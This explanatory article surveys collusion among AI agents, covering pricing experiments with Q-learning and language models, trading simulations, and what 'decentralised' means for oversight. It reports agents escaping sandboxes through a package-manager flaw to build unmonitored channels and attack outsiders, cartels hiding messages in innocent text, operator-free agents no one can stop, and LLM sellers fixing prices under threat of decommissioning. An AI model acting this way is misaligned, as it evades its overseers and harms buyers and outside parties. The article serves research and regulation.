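# Collusion among AI agents in financial fraud, market manipulation and political influence, and why it is hard to regulate without a central operator

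## What collusion between AI agents is, and three meanings of "decentralised"

AI agents collude when two or more of them coordinate in a way that breaks the rules of the system they act in and benefits them, or whoever they serve, at others' expense. Economists and lawyers have long studied collusion between humans, with price-fixing as the standard case. Collusion is now a concern for software too, because AI systems can post, trade, negotiate and pay on their own.

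An AI agent could write the posts for each of a hundred social media accounts, all with a name, a photograph and some months of ordinary posts about football or gardening. In one week, all hundred could post the same false tip to buy an obscure share, each in its own words, and reply to one another with stories of money made. A reader would see a hundred people who seem to have reached the same view separately.

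Much about this group can't be seen from outside. One fraudster may run all hundred agents, or ten fraudsters may run ten each. One agent may assign the tasks, or each agent may look for the others' posts and boost them. There may or may not be someone who can shut the whole group down. Writers use "decentralised" to mean that a group has several operators, that no agent assigns the tasks, or that no one can shut it down. These are separate properties, and they cause different problems.

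### Agents and operators

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as posting, trading or paying, with little human direction at each step. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write and reason in words. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, divides such an agent into perception, a "brain", memory and action. For one of the hundred accounts, perception means reading the site's feed. The language model is the brain and decides what to write, the memory keeps the persona consistent with its earlier posts, and a software tool publishes the result. Older programs that set a petrol price by trial and error also fit the definition, though they don't write text, so agents vary widely in ability.

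The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can change or stop it. This need not be the company that made the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. If a fraudster does so, the fraudster is the operator and the developer cannot stop the agent.

### What counts as collusion

Definitions of collusion differ on secrecy, intent and who has to benefit. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines it as secret coordination that departs from the rules a system's designer intended and benefits the colluders at others' expense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses almost the same wording. The secrecy requirement fits the hundred accounts, which work only as long as readers believe they are unconnected, but it fits petrol prices poorly because every driver can see them.

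Intent is a worse fit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, points out that for simple systems such as trading algorithms it may be hard to speak of an intent to collude at all. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) dropped both conditions, as Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They kept only the benefit at others' expense, and wrote it as a comparison. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be two ways in which all the agents might behave, and let $U^i$ measure how well agent $i$ does. Then $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to $\pi$ if

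$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every colluder } j, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every victim } i.$$

It is strongly collusive if both $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are also Nash equilibria, meaning no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

Rose and colleagues object to this formula for three reasons. It needs a known $U$ for every agent, and nobody has shown that language models have coherent preferences of that kind. An agent may also be a colluder in one round and a victim in the next. Finally, the injured party may not be an agent in the system. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The collusion harmed Hugging Face but left no agent worse off. They therefore look only at actions, and let an outside party, such as the platform operator, decide which are harmful. They also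 require communication, which they define broadly enough to include watching what other agents have done.

It seems right to measure collusion by conduct, and these objections are a good reason to leave secrecy and intent out of the definition. "Benefit" can stay if it means only progress towards the agent's goal or a gain for the person it serves.

"Rules" also has a broad meaning here. A social media site has written terms of use, but a market often has no written rule requiring sellers to compete. Markets work for buyers because sellers compete, so agents that together keep prices high defeat that purpose, though they may break no law. Collusion in this sense is therefore broader than illegal collusion.

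Coordination alone is not an offence. A hundred delivery agents that share traffic reports watch each other, pass on information and adjust, much as the hundred fraudulent accounts do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion, which it calls the "boundary problem", among the field's open challenges. The problem is hardest where agents are meant to cooperate. *Colosseum* (2026), which covers the auditing of agent teams, studies teams that share one goal. In such a team, collusion means that a few members with a hidden objective work together against the shared goal.

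### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and herding

Collusion is explicit when agents arrange it through messages or instructions. For example, two bidding agents collude explicitly if they write to each other and agree to take turns winning auctions. The collusion is still explicit if no one else can read the messages. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes cartels that communicate in plain language from steganographic cartels that hide their messages in innocent-looking text.

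Tacit collusion arises when agents observe and respond to one another without exchanging messages or making an agreement. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each has an agent that sees the other's price every few minutes. Each agent has found that if it cuts its price, the other matches the cut and both stations take in less money, so both keep their prices high.

Herding can look like collusion. Agents herd when they react alike to the same signal, without conditioning their actions on one another's. If the personal assistants of thousands of savers read the same bad news about a bank and move their owners' deposits within the hour, the bank may fail even though no assistant responded to the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises a similar worry about "hyper-switching", in which AI assistants move customers between products so quickly that they set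 off a run on deposits.

An agent that herds bases its action $a$ only on the public signal $s$, so $a = f(s)$. In tacit collusion, its action also depends on the other agents' past actions $h$, so $a = f(s, h)$. In explicit collusion, it depends on messages $m$ between the agents as well, so $a = f(s, h, m)$. One could distinguish herding from tacit collusion by holding the public signal fixed, changing one agent's actions, and checking whether the others respond. A response does not prove collusion, because ordinary competitors also respond to each other, as when a shop undercuts its rivals.

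Researchers can rarely run this test outside a laboratory, and correlation is a poor substitute. Two agents' choices can become correlated because the agents communicate or, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, because a common cause acts on both. Rose and colleagues would ideally require that communication caused the harmful actions, but their definition settles for correlation because they cannot always rerun events without the communication. It might therefore count two agents as colluding if they can see each other and do the same harmful thing because they read the same news.

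The line between explicit and tacit collusion is also blurred. Bidders in American spectrum auctions once signalled to one another through the digits of their bids, so each bid was both a price and a message. Agents could invent many more such codes. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that when agents communicate through channels unfamiliar to people, observers may struggle to notice collusion at all, let alone tell which kind it is.

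### Three origins of harmful coordination

In the simplest case, collusion begins with an order from a human operator who wants to sell a worthless share or run an AI swarm before an election. An AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled personas with lasting identities that pursue a shared aim and adapt to responses. The harmful aim is the operator's, while the agents do the work and perhaps devise some of the tactics.

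Most evidence on malicious groups of this kind comes from simulation. Ren and colleagues, who built one such simulation, describe earlier work as mostly theoretical or confined to toy environments. Researchers can watch every agent in a simulated society, but language models stand in for the people, and real users and moderators may react differently.

Agents can also start to coordinate without a harmful order from anyone. The owners of the two petrol stations each told an agent to make money, and the agents learned to keep prices high because that was more profitable. Each agent did what its owner asked, and the harm came from their combined behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* stresses that this can happen even when the developers never intended it.

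Agents can also go beyond their instructions. According to Rose and colleagues, agents in the Hugging Face incident were inside sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) when they exploited a flaw in a package manager, a tool for installing software, to build channels to one another that nobody had intended or was monitoring. They used these channels to coordinate attacks on outsiders. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, calls the hack inadvertent on OpenAI's part. The incident was real, not simulated, although it began inside a company's own test.

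How the collusion began matters most when deciding who is responsible for the damage. A fraudster who orders agents to collude is an ordinary culprit using new tools. The petrol station owners can each truthfully say that they asked for nothing improper. A company whose agents exceed their instructions has at best been careless. But the origin of the collusion doesn't determine how the agents are organised, which is what "decentralised" describes.

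### Three meanings of "decentralised"

The meaning of "decentralised" was already unclear before AI agents. Paul Baran's early work on communication networks distinguished centralised, decentralised and distributed networks by the pattern of their links. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) says that writers on machine learning now use "decentralised" for systems that do not match Baran's scheme, and use it interchangeably with "distributed", so conclusions about one get applied to the other. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, separated three questions in FEE's *what does decentralization really mean*: how many computers a system consists of, how many people or organisations control them, and whether its interface and data behave as a single object. He considered the three largely independent. For example, one fraudster may control a thousand rented computers on four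 continents.

For colluding agents a slightly different set of distinctions is useful.

**No leader among the agents.** In a leaderless group, no single agent assigns the tasks. Ren and colleagues call this decentralised coordination, in which each malicious agent recognises the others' posts and decides for itself whether to join in. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses the word in the same way, and describes many mixed designs between full central control and full local control. Agents that are decentralised in this sense may have one owner or several. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers favour "decentralised self-governance" for swarms of agents, and the hundred agents they studied all worked for one laboratory.

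**No common owner.** In a many-owner group, different operators run the agents and none controls the whole group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts systems by how they are governed. Under "singular" governance, one organisation deploys every agent and sets the rules alone. Under "federated" governance, several organisations share an environment and a framework that binds them all. In an "open" environment, there is no central authority, and the only common rules are those the public infrastructure enforces.

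An operator-free agent is decentralised in the sense that it runs on infrastructure where **no identifiable party can stop it**. An ordinary agent depends on its operator for computing power, money and passwords, and the operator can withdraw any of them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains how an agent might escape each dependence. The agent would generate its own cryptographic keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides its contents even from the person who deployed the agent. It would buy computing power from networks that sell by contract. Smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, can keep executing their original terms after their authors change their minds.

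*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites an experiment called Spore.fun as a case of such agents running in an open environment, with their own wallets and no human able to intervene. Both works are speculative design, a genre that imagines possible technologies to think about them, so I would treat the word "unstoppable" with some caution. An agent that must buy computing power still has suppliers, and it is unstoppable only if none of them can or will refuse to serve it.

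It is easy to slide between these meanings. *SoK* (2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, presents agents that interact "without a central coordinator" and a tamper-resistant base for their actions as parts of one programme of decentralisation. That may be reasonable for an engineer who wants both. For anyone trying to control harmful groups it is misleading, because each property can occur without the others:

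| Group | Does one agent lead? | One owner? | Can someone stop each agent? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criminal's hundred accounts, which find and boost each other's posts | No | Yes | Yes | Detection |
| Agents from three gangs, with one agent assigning the tasks | Yes | No | Yes, each gang its own | Legal proof and responsibility |
| Agents that one person launched on sealed infrastructure, with one agent in charge | Yes | Yes | No | Shutdown |
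| Rival petrol stations' pricing agents that keep prices high | No | No | Yes, each owner its own | Detection, legal proof and responsibility |

A missing leader mainly hampers detection. Investigators have no orders to intercept and no commanding account that leads to the rest, so they have to infer the group from similar behaviour, which herding and honest enthusiasm also produce. If the police find a single criminal behind the group, that person can still stop all of it. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, leaderless groups did more harm than groups with a leader, but all of those agents belonged to a single malicious group with a shared goal. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents with many owners, and no evidence about agents that no one can switch off.

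Collusion is harder to prove, and responsibility harder to assign, when the agents have many owners. Each operator can produce the instructions it gave, and each set may look harmless. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of tracing emergent coordination back to particular agents the "attribution problem". They add that people can easily copy or modify an agent, so its identity may be in doubt by the time anyone investigates.

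Investigators may know exactly what an operator-free agent is doing and who launched it, and still have nobody a court could order to stop it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes responsibility for such an agent as spread across model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside the sealed environment.

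## How agents come to coordinate without being told to

Two petrol stations across the road from each other can both keep their prices high without any agreement, even though either could win customers right away by cutting its price. Economists explained why human sellers sometimes do this long before software set prices, and most of their explanation also applies to AI agents.

### When undercutting stops paying

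Suppose both stations charge a high price and each earns $C$ per round, where a round is the time between one price change and the next. A station that undercuts the other takes most of its customers and earns $D$ for one round. Then the rival cuts its price too, and the two compete from then on, each earning $N$ per round. Game theorists call the threat of permanent competition after a single price cut a "grim trigger".

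Profit next round is worth less than profit now, partly because the station may have closed by then. Let the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be today's value of one euro earned next round. Colluding for ever is then worth $C + \delta C + \delta^2 C + \dots = C/(1-\delta)$, and undercutting now is worth $D$ plus the competitive profits that follow. Collusion lasts if

$$\frac{C}{1-\delta} \ge D + \frac{\delta N}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-N}.$$

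With $C=15$, $D=22$ and $N=10$, the threshold is $7/12$, or about 0.58. A station keeps its price up if it values a euro earned next round at 60 cents now, but undercuts if it values that euro at 50 cents. The stations don't need to exchange messages, but each must be able to see when the other cuts its price and must expect the other to respond to its own cuts.

Software matters here because it shortens the round. If a station values a euro a year from now at 50 cents and prices change once a year, $\delta$ is 0.5 and collusion fails. If prices change monthly, $\delta$ is $0.5^{1/12}$, or about 0.94, and if they change daily, it is about 0.998. The profits per round, $C$, $D$ and $N$, shrink in proportion, so the threshold stays at 0.58. With daily changes, an undercutter gains one day of extra custom instead of a year's. The legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke argue that such speed could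 bring collusion to markets where it was previously infeasible, according to *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021), a sceptical review of the early literature.

Fast repricing can raise prices even if only one seller can do it. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* describes a hypothetical retailer whose software always prices $3 below its rival, in a market where the competitive price is $15. The rival can't win customers by cutting its price, because the software will still be $3 cheaper. The rival may do better by raising its price and serving the customers who stay, and the software then raises its price too.

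Large groups are harder to hold together. Let $n$ sellers offer the same product to customers who all buy from the cheapest, and let $M$ be the profit a monopolist would make. Each colluder earns $M/n$, an undercutter briefly takes almost all of $M$, and competition drives profit to zero. The threshold becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{M - M/n}{M - 0} = 1 - \frac{1}{n},$$

which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Daily repricing could still clear 0.99 on paper. But all hundred sellers would have to be that patient, notice a cut by any one of them, and read it as cheating and not as a mistake. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021), in *Winning at Any Cost*, conclude from earlier studies that communication is vital to collusion, particularly among more than two firms. A large group that can't talk will usually need something besides self-interest.

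One such thing is a shared goal. If one fraudster runs a hundred accounts, no account gains by defecting, so there is no temptation $D$. Schlechtinger and colleagues tested this by having three learning agents play rock-paper-scissors and rewarding two of them for the third's losses. Without exchanging messages, the pair learned to choose different moves, which denied the third agent its biggest win, beating both at once. The pair came out ahead for about 35 training episodes of 300 games each, after which average scores drifted back to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is very different from a market, though, and the researchers supplied the shared goal themselves.

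The inequality gives the conditions under which collusion can last, but it does not show how sellers start colluding. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, and two sellers who are strangers have no obvious way to move from competing to colluding.

### How trial and error leads to high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave the classic demonstration that programs can make this move, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, an old and simple method by which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for each price $a$ it could charge in each situation $s$, where the situation is the prices both sellers charged last time. After each round it earns a profit $\pi$, finds itself in a new situation $s'$, and corrects one entry:

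$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one round's experience changes the entry. The last term adds the value of later rounds to the estimate for the current choice, so the program can learn that a price cut that is profitable now leads to lower profits later.

1. At first the table holds nothing useful, and each program tries prices largely at random.
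2. Each finds that undercutting a high price pays well in that round, and that low prices on both sides pay badly.
3. If one program happens to answer cuts with cuts, the other's entry for undercutting sinks, because bad rounds keep following the good one.
4. Random trials become rarer, and each program settles on the price with the highest entry. In the simulations that price was well above the competitive level.

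Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response. This punishment faded over several rounds as both prices climbed back.

It helps to know what was at stake in that market, because later experiments reuse it. Each unit costs the seller 1, and seller $i$'s share of demand at price $p_i$ is

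$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

This formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. Per 100 potential customers, a seller earns about 33.7 when both charge the monopoly price, 41.2 in the round when it undercuts the other, and 22.3 when both charge the competitive price. The threshold from the previous section is therefore about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues gave their programs a discount factor of 0.95, well above that threshold, so the programs would earn more over time by colluding than by undercutting, if they could learn to collude.

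Critics doubt that the programs learned to coordinate at all. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argued from simulations of battery operators that the high prices may come from poor exploration. A program may have tried undercutting early on, when its rival was still choosing at random, and recorded a low value for it. Once the rival has settled on a high price, undercutting would be profitable, but the program has nearly stopped experimenting and never corrects that value, so the price stays high.

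If the programs learned to punish price cuts, better algorithms should collude more reliably, whereas if the programs merely stopped exploring too soon, a better algorithm should find the profitable price cut and take it. The response to the forced price cut suggests that the programs learned to punish, since a program that had only stopped exploring has no particular reason to retaliate and then forgive. But this doesn't show that retaliation is what keeps prices up. Dorner raises a more general doubt, that researchers chose markets simple enough to suit simple algorithms and so avoided the problems that real markets cause for machine learning. Q-learning also needs a long training period, in which a real seller would lose money, and competitors can exploit it once it is running.

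Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested for punishment more carefully. Their agents bid for four power generators on a simulated grid with seven nodes, and learned with neural networks instead of a table. The researchers trained them in 18 versions of the market, for 100,000 rounds each, and varied demand, the differences in cost and the limits on transmission lines. They then picked the three versions that looked most suspicious and ran three tests on each:

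- They forced one generator to undercut and checked whether the others punished it and then relented.
- They retrained the agents with almost no memory and little concern for the future, which should make collusion harder.
- They let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid, and checked whether profits rose at first and then fell below the earlier level.

All three markets had high prices, so price alone could not show which ones involved coordination. Two passed every test for it, and the third failed every test. The grid probably caused the third market's high prices. When a transmission line is full, customers behind it must buy from whichever generator can reach them, and that generator can charge more without anyone's cooperation.

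The results of the retraining test were awkward for both sides of the Q-learning dispute. Agents retrained to be short-sighted and without memory no longer retaliated, so the original agents had learned to retaliate. But the retrained agents' bids did not systematically fall, so retaliation can't have been the only thing keeping prices up. One weakness of the design is that during training, though not afterwards, the part of each agent that judges its bids could use information about the whole market, which rival companies would be unlikely to share. The researchers also chose the most suspicious cases, so two out of 18 is not an estimate of how often collusion arises.

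### High prices without any threat

If threats sustain high prices, regulators could try to allow only algorithms that can't make threats. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes problems with this idea.

The best candidates are "no-swap-regret" algorithms. A seller using one might find that it would have earned more by charging 1.60 every time it charged 1.80, but the average gain from any such swap shrinks towards zero over many rounds. When two of these algorithms play each other, they end up in an equilibrium of the single-round game, where threats are useless because there is no next round to carry them out in. Jason Hartline and two graduate students showed in 2024 that this leads to competitive prices in a model of a competitive market.

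Natalie Collina and Eshwar Arunachaleswaran then asked which strategy earns the most against such an algorithm. They found that the best strategy ignores the opponent and draws each price at random with fixed odds, giving a large chance to a very high price and smaller chances to various lower ones. Because its rival's price is so often high, the learning algorithm learns to charge high prices too. The random seller profits by occasionally undercutting it.

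The learning algorithm loses little by this, and both sellers earn nearly the same. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved that the two strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither seller can do better by switching to a different algorithm. Prices stay near the monopoly level even though neither strategy encodes a threat. The exact odds matter little, so a seller could stumble into a similar strategy without skill. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) derive persistent overpricing among securities traders that learn separately, also without communicating.

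Hartline replies that collusion requires at least two parties, and that a seller isn't colluding if it can do nothing to stop the supposed collusion. He would ban all pricing algorithms except no-swap-regret ones, and he and his students devised a way to check whether an algorithm has this property without reading its code. Aaron Roth, who worked with Collina and Arunachaleswaran, offers no remedy and points out that setting prices somewhat unintelligently has never been illegal.

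If tacit collusion is defined as agents observing and responding to one another, Hartline seems to be right, because only one of the two sellers responds to anything, though buyers still pay the high price. The result undermines the hope that a regulator could guarantee fair prices by looking for threats. This problem is separate from the legal need to prove an agreement.

### Language models as sellers

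Language models avoid the main practical objection to Q-learning because they are already trained and can set a sensible price in the first round. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested them in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next round. The agents could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them that the competitor was a machine.

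The researchers wrote two versions of the instructions that differed in a few lines. Both told the agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. The "profit" version then repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The "undercutting" version mentioned that pricing below the competitor typically sells more. The researchers ran each version 21 times.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the profit version, they were considerably higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. Neither text would look suspicious to a shop owner, and asking the model wouldn't help, since ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into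 collusion.

The agents' notes offer some evidence about why. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected the price, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence that warned against a price war, and let the agent choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both interventions also erased the agent's other notes, but they moved the price in opposite directions, so the content of the sentence must have mattered.

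The agents' attempts to avoid a price war explain their high prices better than actual retaliation does. When the competitor's price fell by 10 cents, an agent with the profit instructions lowered its own next price by about 1 cent on average, and one with the undercutting instructions by about a fifth of a cent. These averages may hide a few harsh responses, but they are far milder than a grim trigger strategy, in which a single price cut ends cooperation permanently. A seller could often have cut its price without provoking much retaliation. When one agent had the profit instructions and the other the undercutting instructions, both still priced above the competitive level, but the undercutting agent charged less and earned more.

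In the repeated-game account, agents that put less weight on future profit (a lower discount factor) should collude less. Fish and colleagues found little sign of this in another variation, which added to the undercutting instructions that profit sooner is always preferable to profit later. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. The instruction may have been too vague to test the theory, though, because it gave no discount factor and even an agent with a factor of 0.99 prefers its money sooner.

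These were 2023 models. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with the profit instructions and GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A much more capable model had ample opportunity to discover that undercutting was profitable, yet it still kept prices high. This is evidence against the idea that high prices result only from crude learning, at least for language models.

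Other experiments suggest that collusion depends on which agents are paired and how they are instructed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired language-model agents that varied in patience and model size. Identical, patient agents raised prices by 22% with the DeepSeek-R1 model and by 57% with a recent closed-source model. Differences between the agents weakened the collusion, and short-sighted agents drove prices down. An instruction to avoid tacit collusion, with no advice on how, brought prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, where the cost was about 1. These prices are below the competitive level, so the agents seem to have followed the instruction at their owners' expense. A seller who earns more without such an instruction has little reason to write one.

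Agents can coordinate on what they sell as well as on price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them without being told to. Each could then act as something like a monopolist in its own product.

### Sellers that can talk

Real agents may have email, chat or a shared message board, and they can collude explicitly without an order from anyone. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers, all language models, trade lots of metal in a simulated market for 30 rounds. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, which made $90 the competitive price. In most sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

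The researchers also put pressure on some of the sellers. In the "urgency" sessions, the sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission any agent that failed to keep up its profit margins. In the "oversight" sessions, they learned that a regulator was reading their messages and could revoke their licences.

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price ($) | Sellers' total profit ($) |
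|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| GPT-4.1, messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and urgency | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, urgency and oversight | 96.16 | 450 |

Sellers that could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike during the session. Their reasoning also contained more signs of coordination, according to another language model that scored it. But they earned less in total, because they sold fewer lots. The pricing experiments used a formula for demand, whereas the buyers here could refuse to pay, so sellers that held out for a high price lost sales. The profit figures are rough, since there were only ten sessions with messages and ten without, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

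Pressure had a clearer effect. Regulatory oversight brought the price below $90 when it was the only pressure on the agents, but did almost nothing once their chief executive had threatened them and demanded higher margins.

Collusion over an open channel does not prove anything about agents that have none, and a message box between rival sellers is something of an invitation to collude, though a realistic one. Fish and colleagues, whose own experiment left prices as the only channel, cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Agents can also hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, so an overseer who reads every word may still miss the agreement.

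### Copies of one model

A hundred rival sellers would find it hard to collude by threats, but they might all use the same model. Copies with the same instructions and market data tend to make similar choices, and this could keep prices up in at least two ways.

The simpler way to coordinate is through a shared habit. If a model learned from its training text that price wars ruin everyone, every copy will tend to avoid them, even without knowing that the others exist. This is closer to herding than to collusion, because each copy would act the same whatever the others did. The number of sellers hardly matters, since no copy has to watch or punish the others.

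The more elaborate way requires an agent to reason about a copy of itself. Suppose a seller believes that its rival runs the same model and will make the same choice with probability $\rho$. As before, each seller earns 15 if both keep the price high and 10 if both cut it, and a seller that cuts alone earns 22. Assume that a seller whose rival cuts alone earns 5. The expected profit is then $15\rho + 5(1-\rho)$ from keeping the price high and $10\rho + 22(1-\rho)$ from cutting it. The high price is better if $\rho$ is at least $17/22$, or about 0.77. An agent that reasons this way would cooperate even in a single round, where its rival has no chance to retaliate later.

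Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some object that the agent's choice doesn't cause its double's choice, so cutting the price earns more whatever the double does. Others reply that the agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the double will do. Predicting behaviour only requires knowing which argument a model tends to follow, and every copy of that model will presumably follow the same one.

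None of the pricing experiments shows a model reasoning like this. Fish and colleagues' agents didn't know they were facing copies of themselves, or even machines, so their high prices must have come from habit or from responding to each other. The best evidence that sameness matters is the finding in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that mismatched agents collude less. The results of Agrawal and colleagues' auctions are less clear. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded at $89.37, between $91.44 for GPT-4.1 alone and $88.63 for Claude alone, but the mixed groups made the highest total profit. These differences are again within the margin of error.

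The conditions for a test outside the laboratory may arise without anyone arranging them. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's store for customised chatbots already offers several that help sellers set prices. If competing shops pick the same one, they will be using the same model with the same instructions without having met.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Every result described so far comes from mathematics or simulation. The best-known field evidence concerns German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely around 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) had no direct data on which stations had installed the software, so it inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose at adopting stations that had competitors nearby, but not at those with a local monopoly. Where two stations shared a market,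 margins rose only if both had adopted.

Margins rose only when both rival stations had the software, which suggests that it changed how they competed. If it had only predicted demand more accurately, it should also have helped monopolists and the first of two rivals to install it.

The study doesn't show how the software did so. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have responded to cuts so quickly that cutting was no longer worthwhile. Two neighbouring stations may also have bought the same software from the same supplier. Stations chose whether to adopt the software, so the researchers had to correct for the possibility that those with rising margins were more likely to buy it. The software also predates language models, so the study is evidence that automated pricing can soften competition in a real market, but not that today's agents do.

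Sellers are starting to use language models for pricing too. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the recent adopters of generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research by Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. The faster increases may reflect collusion, but they could also result from tools that estimate what each customer is willing to pay.

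## Agents that rig or destabilise financial markets

Traders that collude usually buy or sell less than they would if they were competing. An investor who knows that a share is underpriced can make money by buying it, but every purchase pushes the price up. Competing investors buy a lot anyway, because if one holds back, another will take the profit. Their buying moves the price towards what the share is worth. If they all hold back, they pay less for each share they buy, and the price stays too low.

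### How traders gain by holding back

Suppose an asset is underpriced by 10, and every unit bought raises its price by 1. Two traders know this and nobody else does. They send their orders at the same moment and both pay the price that results, so if they buy $x_1$ and $x_2$ units, the first trader earns

$$x_1\,(10 - x_1 - x_2).$$

This trader earns most by buying $(10-x_2)/2$ units, where $x_2$ is the other trader's order. If both traders reason this way, each buys 3.33 units, and together they close two thirds of the gap between price and value. If they instead maximise their joint profit and share it, each buys 2.5 units and they close half the gap.

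| | Units bought | Gap that remains | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 each | 3.33 | 11.1 each |
| Both hold back | 2.5 each | 5 | 12.5 each |
| One cheats on the other | 3.75 and 2.5 | 3.75 | 14.1 and 9.4 |

The pair's extra profit comes from the sellers, who now get 5 less than the asset is worth instead of 3.33 less. Lenders and pension funds may lose too, since they rely on market prices to value what they own.

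Under the condition for repeated games, two traders who keep meeting can resist the temptation to cheat if each values a euro earned next round at more than about 53 cents. But they also have to notice cheating, which is harder for them than for petrol stations that post their prices on a sign. A trader often sees how far the price moved but not who traded. Some of that movement comes from noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash for a house. The pair's orders raise the price by 5 if both stick to the plan and by 6.25 if one cheats. That difference of 1.25 is obvious if noise traders usually move the price by 0.1, but nearly invisible if they usually move it by 5.

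### Learning traders in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether software would learn to hold back by itself. Their simulated market extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which informed traders hide their orders among those of noise traders. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes it as a trading game that repeats for ever. A round goes roughly like this:

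1. The informed speculators learn what the asset is worth, and each decides how much to buy or sell.
2. Noise traders add their own orders.
3. A market maker, a dealer who stands ready to trade with anyone, sees the total of all orders but not who sent them, and sets the price.
4. Each speculator works out its profit and updates its strategy.

The speculators were Q-learning programs, the same simple kind that Calvano and colleagues used to simulate shops. They learned to trade less aggressively against each other and earned more than they would have by competing. They could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Goldstein (2026) explains in slides for a European Central Bank forum that they learned to do this in two ways, depending on how much noise there was.

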